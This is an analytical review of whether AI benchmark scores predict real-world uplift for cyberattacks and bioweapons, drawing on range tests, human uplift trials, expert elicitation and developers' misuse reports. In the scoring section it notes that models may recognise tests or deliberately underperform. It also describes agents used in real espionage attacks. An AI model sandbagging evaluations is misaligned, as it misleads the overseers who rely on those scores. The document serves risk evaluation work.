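A failed attempt on a real network could alert its owner, but AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

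Defenders could stop most attacks even if they missed most of an attacker's steps. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of 32 steps, only $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%, of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. Nobody knows the real chance per step for a typical company, so it is hard to convert a range score into a real success rate.

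Adding more machines doesn't solve this problem. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an AI attacker that took full control of every professional and military-grade training network in one set of tests. Some of those networks had more than 20 machines. The paper proposes adding AI defenders that respond during the attack. AISI also plans to add active defences to its ranges.

In a more realistic exercise, AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in its staging environment, a test copy of its systems with the same defences as the live ones. Every model found something worth fixing. This shows that the skills carry over to real software, although finding a flaw is a much smaller achievement than taking over a network.

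An attack can also be possible but not worth the effort to any attacker. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) gives historical examples of capabilities that security researchers studied intensively but that never became practical threats. It recommends that evaluators consider attackers' circumstances and the likely damage as well as technical ability.

### People with chatbots, and agents with little help

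AISI commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 157 participants attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had access to models such as GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1.

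AI access made little measurable difference to whether people completed the attacks. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and five points higher among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI helped them get started. The models' refusals also slowed people down. Half of the AI group met at least one refusal, so the trial measured the models' safeguards as well as their ability.

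The results changed within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs themselves. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers mostly intervened only when a process got stuck.

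People in the trial had to act on a chatbot's advice, whereas an agent acts for the user. This makes the model's score a much better guide to what a user could achieve. But Sperisen and colleagues ran the agents themselves, so they did not measure how many novices would succeed with them. In at least one case, a model also saved time by building on progress another model had left on the target.

The challenges were also much easier than AISI's range, which Opus 4.6 never finished. A trial participant's failure in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what the same person could do with a 2026 agent, and agents that solve these challenges may still fail against harder targets.

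### Asking experts to turn scores into risk

Even a realistic test doesn't measure how much damage criminals would do with a model. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to estimate this by asking security experts what they infer from benchmark results.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that used five puzzles from Cybench, a public set of 40. The researchers ranked the puzzles by how long the fastest human team had taken, from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, experts assumed it was the hardest that a criminal group's AI model could reliably solve, then estimated the chance that the group could create and deploy working malicious software against a large company. They made their estimates alone, discussed them in one of two groups and then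 revised them.

Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the team discarded answers from two who had misunderstood the question.

For the second-hardest puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% or 60%, while both in the other group gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that puzzles are too tidy to reveal much about real operations, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. One expert in the first group moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion, so these results may be closer to two independent opinions than to five. More precise puzzle scores would not settle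 the disagreement, because both groups saw the same scores. Murray and colleagues concluded that the field needs tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials, rather than more puzzles.

The same organisation then modelled nine types of attack, from amateur email fraud to state espionage, in a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each type, the researchers calculated expected harm in dollars per year from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage from each success. They first estimated these four factors without AI, using past incidents and expert review, and then estimated how each would change as models solved harder tasks from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.

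The method required each expert to make 50 estimates per scenario in each of two rounds, with a range and an explanation for each estimate. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. But the results depended heavily on whether people or a model made the estimates. Only one scenario was estimated by both. In that scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the people's on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The people's estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

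Differences between experts' estimates grow when the factors are multiplied. If one expert thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 20% and another thinks 80%, the first will estimate that total risk roughly doubles, and the second that it becomes about 10.5 times as high.

Some results also had little to do with the benchmarks. The largest increase with the AI of the time was for email fraud, although neither benchmark tests deception. The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts left out the rare, very large losses included in the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They acknowledge that their model handles extreme losses poorly and omits improvements in defence. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about the method, objected that attacks might multiply once they became profitable,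 and asked whether such detailed questions work better than asking experts for the total.

Numerical predictions can be checked against data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests reviewing a risk model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but annual figures show no effect. A smaller rise would be harder to detect. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion for the world's annual cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. Researchers could still detect a rise by using the same measure each year, but they would need other evidence to attribute it to AI.

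### The attacks that developers have reported

OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities. It wrote that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster".

A month later, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code to carry out much of the operation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. No model finished AISI's range until the following April, so anyone who had taken the earlier failures as proof of safety would have been wrong. A real attacker can choose an easier target and help the model when it gets stuck.

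Guru and colleagues at Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

This rise is consistent with the growth in test scores, but better detection may explain part of it. Detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the others. The sample also includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and the score measures how concerning an account's activity is, not whether its attacks succeeded.

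Only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) used AI to move through a network after breaking in, which is the kind of activity ranges test. Most used it to prepare attacks. The 54 accounts had unusually high risk scores, but this is weak evidence that such skills cause more harm, because Anthropic's scoring gives that activity extra weight.

By September 2026, AI was doing more of the work in real cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, the model carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose targets and reviewed stolen data. Anthropic says individuals ran multi-victim campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research team Talos, analyzed traces that attackers left behind and found that prior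 skill still mattered a great deal. Novices could build malicious tools, but with limited success. The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical.

These cases confirm that the long, multi-step tasks in cyber ranges resemble work that real attackers want models to do. They can't show how much more harm to expect from a model with a higher score, because the reports have no control group to show what the same attackers would have achieved without AI, and they don't count all the failed attempts.

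Differences in access also distort comparisons between scores and misuse. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which include the strongest performers on AISI's ranges. This may be because Anthropic guards these models more closely, so the lack of observed misuse isn't evidence that high-scoring models are harmless.

Developers can't report attacks they don't detect, and those attacks may differ from the ones they catch. The most skilled attackers are probably better at hiding, and anyone can run an open-weight model on private computers, where its developer can't monitor its use. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on its cyber tests. If attackers switch to open-weight models, developers could report less misuse even as total misuse grows.

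Predictions about the largest possible attacks can't be checked against real cases because no attack of that size has been recorded. *Threat Modeling*, a collection of risk studies from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), includes a study of a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, around ten thousand times the disruption from any recorded cyberattack on a grid. For smaller but still very costly events, researchers again rely on experts. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small group estimated the probability that a self-spreading program would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to help build such a program was widely available.

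## What averages say about extreme performers

Most of the trial results above are averages over volunteers, but the attacks developers fear most would come from unusual people, perhaps using models stronger than any in the trials. Even if researchers established that benchmark scores correlate with uplift, they would want to use that one correlation to predict three different things: how much a model helps an average user, how much it helps the most able or determined user, and how much a new model will help anyone if it scores higher than every model tested so far.

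A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Researchers calculate it from everyone in a sample, and most of those people are near the middle, so it describes ordinary cases best.

### Why a correlation is a weaker guide at the top

Take two measures that correlate at 0.7, which is a strong relationship in research on people, and suppose that both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation is the usual unit of distance from the average, and only about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above it. For someone who is $z$ standard deviations above average on one measure, the best estimate on the other is

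$$r \times z = 0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$$

standard deviations, where $r$ is the correlation and $z$ is 3. This is regression to the mean. Part of what makes a result extreme is luck, or a skill that only that measure requires, and that part doesn't carry over.

Individuals also vary widely around the estimate, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, or about 0.71, so 95% of people who score 3 on one measure score between 0.7 and 3.5 on the other. About 10% of them score 3 or more on the second measure, which is 77 times the rate in the whole population, but the other 90% score lower.

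The overlap shrinks as the definition of "exceptional" gets stricter. At the same correlation, 27% of the people in the top 1% on one measure are also in the top 1% on the other, compared with 16% for the top 0.1%.

Range restriction is a separate problem that arises when researchers study only people already near the top. In this example, the correlation falls from 0.7 to about 0.37 among the top 10% on the first measure and to 0.29 among the top 1%. One extra point on the first measure still predicts the same gain on the second, but people in the top 1% differ so little on the first measure that other things explain most of their differences on the second. *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, an article about research on experts, calls this a "lurking threat". A weak correlation among the best models or scientists is therefore poor evidence that the test is useless.

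Correlations between groups can also mislead about individuals, as the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). In the 1930 US census, states with more foreign-born residents tended to have lower illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53). Among individuals, the correlation was slightly positive (0.12), because immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate but tended to live in states where the native-born were more literate. In uplift research, each model's users are a group. Even if models with higher scores had more successful users on average, the people who rely most on a given model might not do best, and some kinds of users might not gain by switching to a higher-scoring one.

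### If the data are not normal

The figure of 2.1 depends on the relationship staying linear at the extreme, and the range around it depends on the distribution being normal. The distribution also determines how rare it is to be three standard deviations above average. In a normal population 0.13% of people are at least that far above average, but in some other distributions as many as 10% are.

Two measures can also be more closely related among top scorers than a modest overall correlation suggests. Suppose two skills are unrelated in 99% of people, and the other 1% average four standard deviations higher on both. The overall correlation is only 0.14, but a person who scores four standard deviations above the majority's average on one skill has a 97% chance of belonging to the 1%, and so is probably outstanding at the other skill too. A few users who are very good at both biology and getting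 help from AI models could produce this pattern, and they would be hard to detect from the correlation for the whole sample.

A straight line can also overstate what the best users gain. This happens when a model brings almost everyone to the same level and no further, so the relationship flattens at the top.

### Early stars and adult champions

Research on top performers shows how easily these effects cause confusion. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews data on about 34,800 leading adult athletes, scientists, musicians and chess players. It reports that 82% of international-level junior athletes never reached that level as adults, and that 72% of international-level adults had not reached it as juniors. Nearly 90% of those who reached international level did so only as juniors or only as adults.

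That is about what a strong correlation would produce, so it doesn't mean early performance barely matters. By the same calculation, at a correlation of 0.7, about 85% of the people in the top 1% on either of two measures would be in the top 1% on only one of them. For the top 0.1%, it would be 91%. Güllich and colleagues report that athletes who competed in international junior championships had 49 times the odds other athletes had of reaching the senior ones. Most adult champions still come from the juniors who don't make it to the championships, because that group outnumbers those who do by more than 99 to one.

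A test of dangerous ability could have the same weakness. It might be very good at identifying people or models that are more likely than others to succeed, even if most successes came from those it did not identify.

Güllich and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that among the very best adults, higher peak performance goes with *lower* early performance. At their peak, chess players who ranked in the world's top three were rated 48 points higher than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 they had been rated 62 points lower. The two groups had only 15 and nine players, respectively. Much larger groups of athletes show a similar pattern, as do Nobel laureates compared with nominees who never won.

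But selection could create this reversal. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the negative slope among elites is a "mechanical consequence of selection". The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this with simulations and data from chess and athletics. It finds that the pattern depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

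Güllich and colleagues rejected range restriction and regression to the mean as explanations because neither would produce a negative relationship. They are right about both. In the normal example, choosing people by adult performance alone weakens the correlation but never makes it negative. The correlation can become negative, however, if early performance also helps people get into the sample. Suppose a national squad keeps former junior stars even when they are only fairly good, and admits late developers only if they are excellent. Within the squad, the people with the weakest early records will be the best adult performers, even if early success helps everyone. Researchers still dispute how much of the published pattern comes from this kind of selection.

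Anyone who studied only successful attackers, or only the participants who finished a hard trial, could make the same mistake. The least trained people in either group would probably have needed the most help from AI. Training and AI use would then look like substitutes, even if they were unrelated in the full sample and each improved people's chances of success.

### Exceptional users in the trials

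*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that participants' total AI use over the eight weeks of the Active Site trial ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. One might expect a dose-response relationship, with heavier users succeeding more often.

The trial found no clear sign that heavier use of the models improved the odds of success, but it could easily have missed such an effect. The team could test for it only on the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the others. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with heavier use lowering the odds of success by more than a quarter or nearly tripling them. People also chose how much to use the models, and those whose cells kept dying would have had more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit.

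The team also tested whether the benefit from AI varied with people's nonverbal reasoning, biology experience or experience with language models, and found no differences. These tests had little statistical power, because detecting a difference in effect between two subgroups of equal size takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, and even the overall effect on growing cells was not quite significant.

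The odds ratios linking better nonverbal reasoning to success were almost the same for people with only the internet (1.95) and people with AI (1.84). Only the first was statistically significant, but that difference in significance is not good evidence that AI makes up for weaker reasoning.

Active Site admitted only people with little laboratory experience, and 84% of them scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of experience in biology. Because of this deliberate range restriction, the trial included no trained biologists and couldn't show how much more they would gain.

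The study also limited participants to their four-hour sessions and did not allow them to study the tasks at home, so an unusually driven person could not put in the extra hours that an attacker might. The team warns against using the results to estimate the worst case.

Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, comes a little closer to describing strong performers, because a chart shows the average of each group's top half beside the whole group's average. But the top half of a normal distribution averages only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, while a person at the one-in-a-thousand level is 3.1 above it. In the ten-person cohort, the top half is five people. The top half would score above average even if everyone were equally able and only luck separated them, so the chart can't show how much of the top half's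 lead would last if the same people took another test.

### One person in a thousand

Suppose one user in a thousand could do something exceptional with a model. A group of 77 people, the size of the AI group in the Active Site trial, has about a 7% chance of including such a person. A group of ten has a 1% chance. Researchers would need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and they might still mistake that person's success for luck.

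If nobody in a group of 77 succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.8%, or 38 people in every thousand, using the usual 95% limit. A trial this size can therefore rule out only a common ability.

Larger samples alone wouldn't solve the problem, because very different effects can produce the same average. Two models could each raise the success rate from 5% to about 7%, one by giving everybody a slightly better chance and the other by guaranteeing success for 2% of people while doing nothing for the rest. The second is far more worrying if those 2% can find out who they are and try again. A trial that gives each person one attempt, either with AI or without it, would produce the same two success rates for both models. Researchers can tell the models apart only if they test the same people repeatedly or correctly guess which trait identifies the 2%.

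### What a best result adds

The best result in a trial can disprove the claim that no novice can complete a task, however low the average is. Anthropic used this reasoning in its trial of Mythos Preview, when it decided that a single credible plan for a catastrophic scenario would be a sign of notable capability.

Someone who gets a top result with a model might have done as well without it. In the Active Site trial, some people in both groups completed all the core tasks, so a novice can do this work in eight weeks without AI. Averages can also differ between groups when the best results don't. In Anthropic's protocol trial, biologists averaged far fewer critical failures with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, but the best plan in each group had two.

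Best results also improve as groups get larger, even when the people are no more able. In a normal distribution, the best of six people is on average 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 12 is 1.6 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Comparing the best of a large group using AI with the best of a small control group would therefore exaggerate uplift. The best result in any group is also usually partly due to luck, so the same person would probably do worse on a second attempt.

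### Novices or experts

People who study biological risk disagree about which users matter most. The argument for focusing on novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 300 million people, including 200,000 biology PhDs, and one person in a million wants to cause mass death. That gives about 300 such people, of whom 0.2 on average are biology PhDs. If a model adds 0.01 percentage points to each novice's chance of success, it would have to add 15 percentage points to each PhD's chance to produce as many extra successes.

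No feasible trial could detect a gain of 0.01 percentage points, which is one extra success in 10,000 attempts, so part of the disagreement is about whether a novice's chance of success is tiny or effectively zero. If it is tiny, there is more reason to worry about novices, because they outnumber experts. If novices always fail at some step that the model can't help with, 300 of them add no risk and the few experts account for all of it.

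Those who would study experts first also argue that experts should benefit from a new model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial would therefore get its warning late. Past attacks are another reason to study trained people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior US biodefence researcher was probably behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

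Those cases are weaker evidence than they seem because they have the same selection problem as the champions. The attackers are among the few who got far enough to become famous, at a time when that required training. If AI reduces the need for training, future attackers may have less of it.

People with intermediate expertise may gain the most. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts from neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. Chan and colleagues also distinguish between lone actors, organised groups that can pool their skills, and insiders with authorised access. They expect states to gain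 less in relative terms, although even a modest gain could matter more for people with advanced facilities. They recommend reporting uplift separately for each group of users, which seems right because an average across such different people would not describe any group well.

Developers' thresholds are divided in the same way, with some covering people with little or basic training and others covering experts or expert-backed teams. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti calls for pilot studies of expert teams to begin now, but warns that they will be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight. He still thinks the novice result is informative about many other threats, partly because models' benchmark scores appear to be highly correlated across fields.

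### How closely benchmark scores move together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single dimension, a sort of general ability, accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. The share was 79% for leading models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), though the latter covered only 19 models and five benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies that found average correlations between benchmarks of 0.56 and 0.73.

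The correlations among leading models are the most relevant here. They were strong even though range restriction should weaken correlations among models that are all near the top.

There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, although that figure may come from as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts scores well but doesn't fully describe the model. It cites an analysis that found a second dimension, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

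When benchmarks are strongly correlated, a long list of high scores provides less evidence than it seems to. If 12 benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.78, which would give roughly the 79% above, their average is about as informative as 1.3 independent tests. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't remove the flaws they share, such as tidy questions with complete information.

None of these studies measured uplift. They show that benchmarks predict other benchmarks, which is very different from predicting what people can do with a model. *One Capability or Many?* illustrates this difference: structural tests, which examine how scores relate to one another, and predictive tests gave conflicting results for benchmarks of economic work.

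Part of the correlation may also come from progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests measure separate skills. In the same way, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. A developer can also deliberately break the correlation through unlearning, which could leave a model with excellent general scores that gives little help with a weapon.

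### Extrapolating to a new model

Even a near-perfect correlation among existing models can give a bad forecast for a stronger one. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that the user has to get all of them right, and that a benchmark measures how reliably a model handles one step. If $q$ is that reliability, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is $q^{10}$:

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing |
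|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

If researchers had tested only the first three models, they would have found a correlation of 0.94 between the benchmark and success. A straight line fitted to those three results predicts that about 5% of users would finish with the 90% model, but the real figure is 35%. The correlation was high even though the relationship is curved, because a curve is close to a straight line over such a short range.

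The error can go the other way. If users also need materials that a model can't supply, success may level off while scores keep rising. Or a benchmark may saturate while the model's help to users keeps improving. That may have happened with Mythos 5, which impressed experts more than its predecessor despite scoring slightly lower on virology tests.

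## The ways benchmark results mislead

A benchmark gives false reassurance when it levels off while a model's help to users keeps growing, because the model then looks less dangerous than it is. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which a result makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

| Test result | The model would give large uplift | The model would give little uplift |
|---|---|---|
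| Suggests danger | Correct warning | False alarm |
| Suggests no danger | False reassurance | Correct reassurance |

The columns describe what people could do with the model without safeguards, so adding safeguards doesn't move a model from one column to the other. Which column a model belongs in also depends on who the users are and how much uplift counts as large. The same score could be a false alarm about novices and a correct warning about trained biologists.

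### Why most errors go unseen

To count these errors, evaluators would need to know whether each model would actually help an attacker, and they rarely learn that from real-world use. When test results indicate danger, the developer adds safeguards. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the model may never have been much help, or nobody may have tried. Banks have the same problem with rejected loan applicants, because they never find out which ones would have repaid.

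If a benchmark result wrongly suggests that a model is safe, the developer releases it with lighter safeguards, and the error might be discovered only after a disaster. Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that this could take many years. Developers might never learn that a result overstated the danger, although people immediately notice the drawbacks of the extra safeguards. When Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards in 2025, for example, it warned that they might occasionally affect legitimate queries.

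Researchers can fill some of this gap with trials that give volunteers a harmless task and a model without its usual safeguards, as Active Site did. But the result shows which column the model belongs in only for that task and for people like the volunteers.

### Causes of false alarm

On VCT, a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, a result that *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* cites as evidence that models can give practical assistance. But the model still got most of the questions wrong. Experts had also written the questions, whereas a novice with a failed experiment would first have to work out what to ask. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone with the model has a better adviser than most virologists.

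Even trained scientists find it difficult to get useful answers from a model. In September 2026 Anthropic described an exercise in which scientists on its fellowship programme planned a catastrophic scenario with Mythos 5.1. They had to draw on their own subject knowledge to phrase their questions well. Across Anthropic's exercises with the model, people who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

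Benchmarks made up of well-posed questions can overstate how much a new model helps novices, who may pose questions badly. Suppose a model answers 60% of well-posed questions correctly and 10% of badly posed ones, and a novice poses one question in four well. The novice gets a correct answer 22.5% of the time. If a new model answers 80% of the well-posed questions correctly and does no better on the rest, its benchmark score rises by 20 points, but the novice's success rate rises by only five points, to 27.5%. This problem has probably shrunk, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 cope much better with poor prompts.

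Benchmarks can also use unusually clear evidence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out that existing tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers. Everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A model that reads published figures well may be much less useful for interpreting a blurred photograph of a confusing result.

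Some tests measure help that an attacker doesn't need. Jia and colleagues observe that certain kinds of expert judgement are hard to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous outcome, so a model could answer difficult questions about them without making an attack more likely. Other tests measure skills that people can learn without AI. In the Active Site trial, AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells, which more than half of the control group managed without it. But if better tools made the hardest step easy, a step that hardly mattered before might become the main difficulty, and an earlier high score on that step would then indicate a real risk.

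Finally, the internet may already provide what the benchmark measures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024 in which eight people followed basic protocols, some with Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. On tasks like these, a model with an excellent score adds little. Anthropic also took the result as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people had suggested, which is not especially comforting.

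A generous control condition can hide uplift in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial, novices scored slightly lower with AI than without it on the long-form virology tasks. The researchers had given participants the published paper behind the task, which they think turned a literature search into a reading exercise and probably reduced the room for uplift. Someone who had to start from nothing might have gained more from a model. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

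### Weak elicitation and the token budget

A model can also score low because evaluators did not get its best performance out of it. Outside reviewers raised this concern about the RNA design test that Anthropic developed with Dyno Therapeutics, for which 57 human specialists set the standard.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a graphics processor, one million tokens and two hours for running tools, while the specialists had two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the specialists received two to ten times the model's resources. They priced a million tokens at $50 and an hour of a comparable scientist's time at $150 to $250.

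At those prices, a specialist who used the full two or three hours would cost $300 to $750, or six to 15 times as much as the model's tokens. The gap could be wider, because AISI's cyber attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 cost less than a dollar per million tokens, so $50 may be far too high an estimate for this kind of work.

Equal cost is a questionable standard, though, because CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars, which could easily spend thousands on a task that mattered to it. Compared with what such a team could spend, the model's budget would have been low even if the specialists had received no more.

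It is less clear whether a larger token budget would have raised the score. The model might have reached the two-hour limit on tools before it ran out of tokens, and more tokens may not help a model without a good idea. AISI's models kept making progress up to 100 million tokens, a hundred times the RNA budget, but they were attacking simulated networks, where a model can check immediately whether a step has worked. Testing a biological sequence usually requires a laboratory. Even if a larger budget allowed more designs, the team would still have to recognise the best one.

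The reviewers accepted that it was hard to be certain without more information and asked for results at larger budgets. A better score alone would probably not have reversed the decision on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 mainly because of the model's weak ideas and poor strategic judgement, which this test doesn't measure.

### Refusals and scoring

Most scoring rules count a model's refusal to answer as a wrong answer. That makes sense when evaluators want to know how much help the public will get from the released product, but it can understate how much the model could help someone who had stolen it or got around its safeguards.

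Zhang and colleagues ran each of four models ten times on the long-form virology tasks and scored refusals as zero. They list refusals as a limitation of the results. Cai similarly writes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that models match the median expert on another SecureBio benchmark, "at least those that don't refuse".

A few refusals can determine whether a score close to a threshold exceeds it. Anthropic counts a long-form virology score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on the first task. If a model averages 0.81 when it always answers, refusing one attempt in 50 would bring its score below 0.80.

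Anthropic tries to avoid this by testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. For Mythos 5.1, it used an earlier helpful-only version in the human exercises and for several of the automated scores. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, which is plausible where results were far from a limit but harder to accept for a score of 0.81.

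Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or deliberately underperform, and either could make a score too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Even when a model doesn't refuse, the scoring rule can make its score too high or too low. Anthropic uses a SecureBio test in which models design pieces of DNA and an automatic grader checks the designs against five criteria. Anthropic warns that the grader may pass some designs that would not work and reject some approaches that might. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten targets, well short of the lower level of concern, which requires all ten. That low score could be falsely reassuring if the grader rejected good designs, and a higher score could have been a false alarm if it passed bad ones. Anthropic plans to retire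 the test because it increasingly doubts that the results indicate whether a design would work.

### Abilities that no test covers

Cai explains that SecureBio builds each test to measure one capability, then combines tests to cover those relevant to a particular kind of attack. This makes individual scores easier to interpret, but a capability can go unmeasured if nobody thought to include it. VCT, for instance, scores only single replies, so it doesn't measure how well a model helps someone through a long series of failures.

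The abilities that matter can also change. An older model could explain how to use specialised protein-design software, but the user had to carry out the steps. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly run some of these design processes themselves, and that experts can use agents to test far more designs than before. A question-and-answer benchmark would miss both developments because it measures a model's knowledge rather than how much work it can do.

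*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some newer tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, a model has to invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and graders score each method's novelty separately from its accuracy. OpenAI uses this test because it believes scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is "hard to anticipate". In another, the model has to predict whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis.

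These tests cover abilities that VCT and LAB-Bench leave out, but a new test can be too small to give much reassurance. The prediction test uses 21 experimental results from seven academics. If every prediction were a yes-or-no question with even odds, a model would need at least 15 correct answers before guessing became an unlikely explanation. A model that was right two-thirds of the time would average only 14, so the test could easily miss a useful ability.

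### Results that newer models overtake

Even an accurate result can give false reassurance if people apply it to a later model. Human trials are especially prone to this because they take so long. Active Site's participants received Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended in August 2025, and the team reported its results the following February. By then, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* notes, specialised biology systems had appeared that made significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols.

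The computer-based trial had a similar problem. Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and only 11% of participants used it. The large uplift in the trial therefore came mostly from other models, and the results can't show how much Opus 4 helped.

Evaluators can easily rerun a benchmark on each new model, but they usually keep comparing the results with the same expert score. For VCT, that score comes from experts who worked without AI. It is still useful for judging a model's knowledge, but less and less useful for judging how a new model compares with the tools people already have.

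### Misreading a null result

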